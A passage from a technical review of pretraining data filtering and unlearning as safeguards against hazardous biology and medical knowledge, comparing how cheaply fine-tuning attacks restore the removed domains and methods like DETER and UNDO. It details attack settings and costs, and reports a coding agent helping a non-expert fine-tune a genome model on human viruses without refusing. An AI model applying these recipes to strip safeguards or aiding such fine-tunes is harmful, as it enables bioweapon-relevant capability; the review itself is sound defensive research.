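which rises with *C*. The same trend appears in other work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text and removed the proteins of viruses. The effect on viral proteins grew as the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They add that Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

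All these models are very small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Labelling errors

Critics of filtering argue that good labels are hard to get and that a capable model can learn from a few mislabelled passages. Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less when the rate was already high. Their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens, but those labels also contain mistakes, so the classifier's true error rate is unknown.

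A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes any text with even a slight chance of belonging to the target domain. This deletes nearly all of the domain and a lot of harmless text, but large models can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that, given enough scale, more aggressive filtering improved the trade-off between removing medicine and keeping other subjects. The extra filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything, so a developer would need a larger model to make up the loss.

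Token classifiers can also learn from crude labels. Rathi and Radford trained them on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text it came from, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. They also used a very weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one that labeled its data, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the weak one it learned from. This gives token-level filtering a practical advantage where expert labels are scarce.

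O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. In a test that included web pages, their keyword search found 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. About a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than in a web corpus, so the share of flagged documents that were harmless was probably higher in the actual filtering. The classifier also wrongly removed some documents, including a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. It was trained only on English text, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect caused errors on translation exercises.

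A good score on a test set doesn't guarantee a good filter. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model working from written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by a small fine-tuned model with 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small one. Filtering with both slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, whereas filtering with the small one alone lowered it. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

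### Nearby knowledge

Better classifiers would keep the text about the basketball tournament, but developers would still have to decide where a domain ends. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medicine and left public health and epidemiology in the corpus. Another developer might reasonably choose a different boundary. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. The loss was not significant at the threshold they chose, but that threshold also limited how much the filter removed.

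O'Brien and colleagues protected nearby knowledge by replacing what they deleted. In mid-training with the weak filter, they filled the gap with documents that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still saw about as much science as before. This may be why it did better on MMLU than the model trained with the strong filter. They regard the remaining false alarms as an engineering problem, which seems right for news about oil prices but not for papers that really are dual-use.

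The overlap between fields also limits what filtering can remove, because a model can apply what it learned from related fields. Maiwald and colleagues measured this by having models predict how mutations affect proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved on viral proteins by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experiments. The filtered ones had seen no proteins labelled as viral but still improved by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. Filtering mainly worsened predictions for one family, the retroviruses, and hardly changed those for the family that includes influenza. Protein sequences are unlike text, so the percentage may not apply to language models, but a filtered language model could also learn some virology from general biology.

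Besides filtering out the subject, O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false information about biological threats to the mid-training data, hoping to disrupt whatever knowledge remained. In most of their tests, this didn't help, and it sometimes raised the model's scores. They suspect that the documents familiarised the model with biological vocabulary, which made it better at guessing.

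Glarou and Jaggi had more success by also training the model not to predict the deleted documents. Their method trains on the filtered corpus as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. In their model of 1.03 billion parameters, this raised the loss on medical answers by 4.09 over the unfiltered model, compared with 1.27 for document filtering alone. The loss on biology rose by 0.59 instead of 0.44, and the loss on general text barely changed. The method also made the medical knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. Document filtering alone had evidently left much medical knowledge in the model, which the extra steps suppressed. The method was less selective in the smallest model, where it raised the loss on biology by 1.01, compared with 0.49 for document filtering alone.

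### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

A filtered model may answer a question about botulism with confident nonsense when a refusal would be safer. Some earlier work suggested that filtering makes refusals harder to teach, since a model that has never seen harmful text may not recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal then refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions more often. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

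Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, nearly all medical terms are unfamiliar, which makes them a reliable signal. But models trained with token filtering had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, because both were equally unfamiliar. A developer who filters out all of medicine would therefore find it hard to teach the model to refuse questions about one branch and respond differently to another.

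Filtering seems to work less well for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues tested two safety-trained models from another research group, each with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which was trained on a corpus without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning, and it complied more often when prompts contained examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. A model needs specific source text to learn the details of a virus, but it can form an insult from ordinary words.

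### Information in the prompt

Filtering keeps information out of the weights, but a prompt can still supply it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the WMDP forget set. A language model wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract to answer, even when their training data had also been filtered. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

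Filtering gives little protection against questions that a single paper answers if the model has a search tool, because the model can find the paper's abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could run the same search without the model, so the model would add little to the danger. This reply is fair for a simple lookup but less convincing for a task that requires combining dozens of papers, where the model could supply skills that the user lacks.

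It's unclear whether a filtered model could manage such a task. The questions tested only whether a model could find an answer in a short passage. Rathi and Radford's filtered models used medical terms from the question in their answers, but almost always incorrectly. But those models were small, and Rathi and Radford accept that a more capable one might learn what it needs from a few retrieved examples. They argue that filtering would still help, because such a model would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, where a monitor could detect it. This only works if the developer runs the model and can monitor its reasoning.

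A company that runs its own model, rather than publishing the weights, can control who gets which capabilities, so a filtered model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, and approved virologists need more capabilities than the public does. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users a version of the model with access to a database of dual-use research. Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing material back into a separate copy, which they expect to be reasonably efficient for a developer.

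## How much fine-tuning does it take to bring the domain back?

A developer who filtered out virology can train it back into a private copy, and anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. How well filtering protects an open-weight model therefore depends on how much training this takes. Four teams have measured it, under rather different conditions:

| Study | Largest model | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning data | The attack ends |
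|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | Biology papers | After 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | About 36 billion | Medical papers | When the model matches an unfiltered one |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | Viral protein sequences | After 5,000 steps (1.31 billion tokens), noting when the model matches an unfiltered one |
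| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | About 21 billion | Medical papers | When the model matches an unfiltered one |

An attack that stops after a fixed amount of fine-tuning can show that a defence held for at least that long, but not how much fine-tuning would break it. Training until the model matches an unfiltered one does measure that amount, but a weak unfiltered model is easy to match, and all the unfiltered models in these studies were weak by current standards.

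### Filtering and unlearning under attack

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set, the biology papers they had also used to build their keyword filter. They attacked each model four times, twice updating all its weights and twice training only low-rank adapters. Each attack went through the set twice, in steps of 16 passages. Mixing in Wikipedia text did not make the attack stronger.

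The filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could withstand. Earlier methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and Lee, Foote and colleagues had tested their distilled students for no more than 500. An attacker needs biology texts to undo filtering but not to undo circuit breaking, which even fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model increased its resistance to fine-tuning slightly at most.

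Filtering did worse against another form of tampering, in which the team altered the model's activations instead of its weights, using 32 sample questions to tune the alterations. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models couldn't see the options. The team suspects that the alterations taught the models to guess from the options rather than uncovering any knowledge of biology.

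Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They tried several learning rates and kept the fastest, as a competent attacker would. They also ran the same attack on models that had gone through 1,000 steps of RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU models, those trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

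Both teams describe filtering as about ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than unlearning, but they compare different methods. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents and compared the result with circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford found the tenfold advantage with token filtering, while their document filter was only slightly more resistant than RMU, possibly because many of the documents it kept contained some medical text that the model could learn from before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had a narrower target and a deliberately broad filter.

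Rathi and Radford's results also show that a model's loss on the removed domain before an attack is a poor predictor of how well it resists the attack. The RMU model's initial loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Its loss then dropped steeply within a couple of steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This fits the earlier evidence that RMU disrupts a model's use of knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights.

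### The attack on protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere were more pessimistic about filtering. Their models are based on ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent of the corpus. Their widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

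They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 viral sequences. They tested the models only at intervals, usually every 500 steps, so they give each result as a range. The table shows how much computation the models needed to match unfiltered ones on two tasks, in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations):

| Model size | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
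|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The case that needs the most compute, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, would take 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a high-end processor. At $4 an hour, that would cost $47 to $79.

The figures for hidden amino acids are for the group of proteins that recovered most slowly, which come mainly from viruses that infect bacteria. More dangerous viruses needed less fine-tuning. The 650-million-parameter model caught up on pathogens from official biosecurity lists after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs. By the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, it had already caught up on influenza A and on other human viruses outside those lists. Filtering had barely affected performance on influenza A, so there was little to restore. It had reduced performance on the other human viruses more than on any other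 group, but they were still among the quickest to recover.

The recovered models seem to be as good as unfiltered ones. After further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two kinds of model scored within 0.001 of each other on new viral proteins (a perfect score would be 1). The attack made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, it closed a loss gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins and raised the loss on non-viral ones by 0.011 to 0.026.

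Even training on data that the filter had allowed through restored some of the lost performance. When the team trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on mutation measurements for non-viral proteins only, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That rise equals 63 per cent of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models before this training. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so much of the gain probably came from improved general skill at the task. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such gain from training on Wikipedia, but a typical Wikipedia article is much less related to virology than non-viral proteins are to viral ones.

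Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so a fully trained model might have taken longer to restore.

### Ten times more resistant and under $100

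Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100. This is compatible with a tenfold advantage over unlearning, because the advantage is a ratio between two attacks and the dollar figure is the price of one. If *T* is the number of fine-tuning tokens and *N* the number of parameters, then

$$\text{relative resistance}=\frac{T_{\text{filtering}}}{T_{\text{unlearning}}},\qquad \text{cost}\approx\frac{6NT}{uF}\,p$$

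Here 6*NT* is the usual estimate of the operations needed to train a model with *N* parameters on *T* tokens. *F* is the number of operations a processor can perform in an hour at full speed, *u* is the share of that speed reached in practice, and *p* is the processor's hourly price.

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which takes about 13 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at 34 per cent of its full speed and costs $4 an hour. On those assumptions, the attack would take about ten hours on one H100 and cost a little over $40. Maiwald and colleagues' own estimate is $50, based on the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported and a slightly more expensive processor. By the same reckoning, undoing an unlearning method that fails after 300 steps would cost about $1.50. Filtering would then be more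 than 30 times as resistant, but the price of either attack would deter few attackers.

The $50 figure assumes that 10,000 steps restore what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues ended the attack there, after two passes through the papers, and report that the filtered models resisted up to that point, so a full recovery could cost more. But they say a better attack might succeed sooner. They also accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the processors, code and expertise to run thousands.

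Relative resistance helps a developer choose between methods because it doesn't depend on the price of computing, but it doesn't show whether attackers could afford an attack. Pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 processor-hours, so an attacker would need less than a thousandth of the developer's computation. Attacking a model 100 times as large with the same number of tokens would cost around $5,000, which might deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group.

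### Access to data and skill

All these prices assume the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data may become the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so they infer that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert work. If so, the data for their attack would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation. WMDP is also a fairly harmless stand-in, and a collection of dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. They add that little is known about how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the attack's success.

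How much this helps depends on the domain. Medical papers and most viral protein sequences are freely available, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their estimates. Papers on dual-use virology are also easier to find than the practical know-how that laboratories never publish. An attacker who could collect all of that know-how might have little need for the model.

Maiwald and colleagues see some hope in restricting access to data. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, performance on the others mostly held up. A model therefore seems to need sequences from a particular family to predict its proteins well, and an attacker without those sequences would struggle to restore the skill. But access controls don't affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

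The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Such genomes are public, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on them. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the lost capability they restored. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also conclude that filtering alone does not protect biological models.

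Some attackers may have the data but lack the skill to fine-tune a model. Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf, are reducing the skill required. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research institute GovAI, describes a test in which someone without expertise in biology used the agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. It took one weekend, and the agent never refused to help. GovAI considers the risk from the altered model low because other public models already outperform it.

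### Gradient ascent during pretraining

Filtering leaves some knowledge of the target domain in the model, and a further defence can work against that knowledge while the model is still learning. This is the aim of DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026. It adds occasional steps of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents to ordinary pretraining on a filtered corpus. With the simplest kind of training update, each of these steps is

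$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D_F)$$

where *L* is the ordinary prediction loss, η is the current learning rate and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the loss go up instead of down. The documents *D*<sub>F</sub> are the most medical ones in the original corpus and make up 5 per cent of its tokens, whereas the filter removes 20 per cent.

Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to ruin its general abilities. DETER runs 50 steps of ordinary training between ascent steps. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary steps keep reinforcing useful predictions while the ascent steps counteract medical ones. They compared gradient ascent with six other objectives, including entropy maximisation, in their smallest model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

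They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. This took the following numbers of tokens, in millions:

| Model size | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
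| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Undoing DETER took 3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. The largest model used slightly weaker suppression and a slightly stronger token filter to keep general performance comparable across sizes.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered, so their figures for RMU measure the two defences together. In the largest model, adding RMU raised the number of tokens needed by about half. RMU seems to do better here than in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where it was easier to undo than document filtering, but they used it in place of filtering.

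The results for token filtering are harder to reconcile. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that undoing token removal took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi found that it took a little over twice as many. Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger than Glarou and Jaggi's, and they set each filter at the threshold where its classifier performed best, while Glarou and Jaggi removed 20 per cent of all tokens with both filters. Either difference could matter, and neither team tested them separately.

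An experiment with DETER's optimizer gives another example of forgetting that doesn't last. The optimizer, which updates the weights, keeps running averages of past updates. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for ordinary and ascent steps. When they used shared averages in a 224-million-parameter model, the loss on medical text rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, so the model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack, and the model ended up easier to restore than the one with separate averages. Sharing also did far more damage to biology.

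The timing of suppression also involves a trade-off. In a 521-million-parameter model, starting suppression 60 per cent of the way through pretraining gave 16 times the resistance that document filtering did, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the start. But the later start raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02 instead of 0.70.

DETER's advantage is smaller on medical questions than on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest models to about 0.08 per cent of the pretraining tokens, or roughly 16 million tokens for the largest. By the end, the models with token filtering scored as low on medical questions as the models with DETER. DETER still resisted the attack better than document filtering alone.

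In absolute terms, even DETER is easy to undo. Undoing document filtering takes 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, and undoing DETER takes 2.09 million, or around 20 novels. By the cost formula above, the attack on DETER would take less than a minute on one H100 and cost about four cents, though finding the best learning rate would take several attempts. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining. Although an attack costs very little to begin with, their results show that a developer can multiply that cost without much further harm to general performance.

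### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover the domain, and that this share falls faster with size for RMU than for filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed grows with model size. But the two teams set their pretraining budgets differently. Rathi and Radford used about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model saw about 30 times as much text as their smallest, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

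Larger models can take more fine-tuning to restore, even as that fine-tuning becomes a smaller share of pretraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which also used about 20 tokens per parameter, the attack on DETER needed 0.39 million tokens for the smallest model and 2.09 million for the largest. The attack grew more than fivefold, but the pretraining budget grew ninefold, so the attack's share of it fell from 0.017 to 0.010 per cent.

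The budgets don't explain the whole disagreement. For document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens needed fell slightly as models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. In the protein models, the number rose. Dividing Maiwald and colleagues' computation figures for hidden amino acids by the operations needed per token gives about 0.26 to 0.39 billion tokens at 150 million parameters and 0.92 to 1.05 billion at 650 million. At 3 billion parameters, the range is 0.79 to 1.31 billion, so it is unclear whether the largest model needed more tokens than the 650-million-parameter model on this task, although it did need more on the effects of mutations.

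Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer tokens, because they learn more from each step of fine-tuning. The larger protein models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, so they needed more tokens overall. In Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

The length of pretraining may matter too. In the protein model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.058 after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000. A model trained on more data per parameter may therefore have more to recover. The largest protein model was trained on about 105 tokens per parameter and O'Brien and colleagues' models on about 80, compared with 20 in the two studies of medicine.

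An attacker has to supply the total computation, whatever fraction of pretraining computation it represents. That total rose with model size in both studies that give figures for several sizes, because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on document filtering, the attack on the largest model used about a quarter fewer tokens than the attack on the smallest, but about seven times as much computation. None of these experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters, so they can't rule out the reversal that Rathi and Radford fear in very capable models.

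## Does distilling an unlearned model make the removal last?

A developer with a finished model would have to pay for pretraining again to filter its corpus, and a little fine-tuning undoes ordinary unlearning. To find out whether a better unlearning method could solve this, Lee, Foote and colleagues tested the best result such a method could produce, which is a trained model whose outputs match those of an oracle.

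### Copying an oracle

The experiments used two small test beds. In the first, the model should lose Korean, and the ordinary model and its English-only oracle each have about 100 million parameters. In the second, the model should lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A model of about 300 million parameters was trained on English text and a million generated practice problems, roughly 100 million tokens in total. Some problems were equations and others were short stories about marbles or cookies, with multiplication going no higher than 20 times 20. The oracle was trained on extra English instead of the multiplication and division problems.

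Lee and colleagues then trained each ordinary model to match its oracle's predictions on text from both the target and retained domains, a method they call oracle matching. They also trained a student with random starting weights on the same predictions. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to the oracle's.

The team then attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on the target domain for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They ran each attack at ten learning rates and, at every measurement, used the result from the rate that had restored the most ability. The matched model relearned the domain much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

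Since the outputs were the same before the attack, the difference must lie in the weights. The matched model had learned to suppress its Korean ability, but it started from weights trained on a billion tokens of Korean. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves more generally that a model can match a retrained model's outputs exactly on a dataset and still differ from it internally, even in ways a linear probe could detect. The theorem shows only that such models can exist, whereas oracle matching produced one through ordinary training.

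Very small networks give a clearer view of what stays behind. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each a set of inputs that must all be true. These networks are simple enough that a researcher can read the clauses off the weights. The team removed one clause by gradient ascent, by distillation into a new network, or with a task vector, which means training a copy harder on the clause and then subtracting the resulting change in weights. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and noted when it could again recognise the clause 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the median number of epochs:

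| Removal method | Fine-tuning on the removed clause | Fine-tuning on all clauses | Fine-tuning on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the weights. The edited weights were within a cosine distance of 0.02 of the originals, while the distilled network's were at about 1 (0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle). During fine-tuning, the edited networks' weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original edit. The training was therefore undoing the removal rather than teaching the clause again, which explains how unrelated data could bring it back. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Kodama and colleagues distilled only on examples without the removed clause, so they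 needed to know which examples those were.

### Replacing the oracle with an unlearned model

A developer who had an oracle would have no need of unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore put an unlearned model in its place as the teacher, in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. A student with the same architecture and random weights trains on the original pretraining text to minimise

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{t}\sum_{v}p_T(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

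where *p* with the subscript *T* is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, and *p* with the subscript θ is the student's. The loss reaches zero when the two agree at every position. The student does process Korean pages during this training, but the token that really came next plays no direct part in the loss. If the teacher finds every token equally likely on a Korean page, the student learns to do the same.

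Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU as the unlearning step. Entropy maximisation worked best for later experiments. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss from uniform guessing, and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. With all three methods, the distilled student relearned the target domain more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as the oracle. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic, where it had also done worst at separating the two domains. They think that when the suppression is too weak, some of the capability passes to the student.

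The 500-step attack was larger relative to pretraining than the 10,000-step attack that O'Brien and colleagues used. Its 8 million tokens were about 0.4 per cent of what the language model saw in pretraining, compared with less than 0.06 per cent for the longer attack. On arithmetic, it was strong enough for the oracle to get half of the target problems right. A removal method can hardly resist relearning better than the oracle, which had never learned to multiply or divide. At best, distillation makes a model as hard to restore as a perfectly filtered one, and filtering has so far taken little training to undo in absolute terms.

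Some researchers doubt that distilling an unlearned model differs much from filtering the data. In the discussion under Lee and colleagues' post, one of them described an RMU model as producing noise when text looks harmful and behaving normally otherwise. On that view, distilling it amounts to filtering the corpus with a classifier inside the teacher, and a developer could train an ordinary classifier on the same few labels. The team replied that a developer can repeatedly test and adjust the unlearned model before the compute-intensive distillation step, whereas the effect of a filter only becomes clear once the new model exists. The critic answered that good behaviour on a test doesn't establish that the model produces noise on all the relevant pretraining text, which is what matters for the student. Neither side had compared the two kinds of teacher on harmless text, which would settle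 the question.

### Partial damage

Unlearn-and-Distill trains a whole model from scratch. To save some of that computation, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where θ with the subscript "suppressed" stands for the weights after unlearning and *N* is random noise, drawn in the way that developers usually draw a new model's starting weights. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far to shrink the old weights. The noise scale β sets how much noise to add in their place. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. When both are 1, nothing of the old model is left and the method turns into Unlearn-and-Distill.

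The damaged model then serves as the student and the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Distillation continues until the student is back to 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retained domain, or until it has gone through the pretraining corpus once. The more damage there is, the longer this takes. To measure what the extra computation buys, the team placed each model on a scale between its unlearned teacher and the oracle:

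$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each *P* is a model's performance on the target domain under attack. A score of 0 means the damage and repair added no resistance beyond unlearning alone, and 1 means the model resisted the attack as well as the oracle.

Robustness rose with α on both test beds. For Korean, it grew roughly in proportion to the computation, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, it improved little until α reached about 0.55. The noise scale, β, mattered much less. In the language model, values between 0.05 and 0.5 usually worked at least as well as the standard value of 1, and the team later found that shrinking the weights without adding any noise can also be effective. At its strongest, UNDO matched the oracle with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train one.

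Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with other methods designed to resist fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where small changes barely affect the outputs. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget set. UNDIAL distils altered predictions into the model without first damaging the weights. Several of these methods performed well before the attack but lost much of their effect over 500 steps. UNDO, with α at 0.6, stayed closer to the oracle at every attack length tested.

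The critic who compared the method to filtering found these results underwhelming. Reaching a robustness of 0.5 took about 30 per cent of the computation of training from scratch, and the critic had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1 per cent. Lee and colleagues accept that 30 per cent is a lot of computation but point out that developers previously had no option between light unlearning and a full retraining. The critic did come to see one practical use for UNDO, as a trial that a developer could run at about 10 per cent to check that the unlearned model makes a good teacher before committing to a complete distillation.

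Bruce Lee, the first author, has since become more pessimistic, arguing in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that lasting unlearning may be impossible in today's models without a lot of compute. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities at once, so permanently removing one ability means rebuilding much of what supports the others. Lee thinks lasting removal requires heavy damage to the weights, though such damage doesn't guarantee it, and expects the amount needed to depend on the model's size, its training and the capability being removed.

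The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't show that the damage has to be spread over the whole network. UNDO shrinks every weight by the same fraction, whether or not it relates to the target domain. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared unlearning methods across several benchmarks and model families and found that how far the weights moved was a rather unreliable predictor of how well a model resists relearning. A better predictor was whether the changes fell on weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set. If researchers could find the forget-set weights in a large model, they might get the same resistance with much less damage and a shorter repair. Several people in the discussion of UNDO also suggested targeting the damage, and the UNDO team agreed that the idea was promising.

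### The test on Gemma

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a realistic target, the biology and cybersecurity domains of WMDP, using Google's Gemma-2-2B. The WMDP papers in the forget and retain sets differ in many ways besides their subject, and the researchers suspected that unlearning methods were picking up on those differences, so they had another language model turn the forget-set papers into questions and answers. They unlearned each domain with entropy maximisation or RMU, shrank the weights by a quarter (α of 0.25, β of 0), and repaired the model on 300 million tokens of educational web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations.

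They attacked the resulting models by training them on several mixtures of papers, questions and Wikipedia text, at different learning rates, and judged each model by the most successful attack on it. UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant in both domains. But the repaired models scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU on average, and some of the rival methods offered about as good a balance between resistance and general ability, whereas UNDO had clearly led on the small test beds.

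The team attributes this to the repair being far too short. It used 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion on which Gemma-2-2B was originally trained. Heavier damage made the problem worse. The original model scored 55 per cent on MMLU. After the same repair, it scored 49 per cent with α at 0.25, 37 per cent at 0.35 and 25 per cent at 0.6, which is no better than guessing. The team therefore had to use light damage on Gemma, while the successful comparisons on the small models used an α of 0.6.

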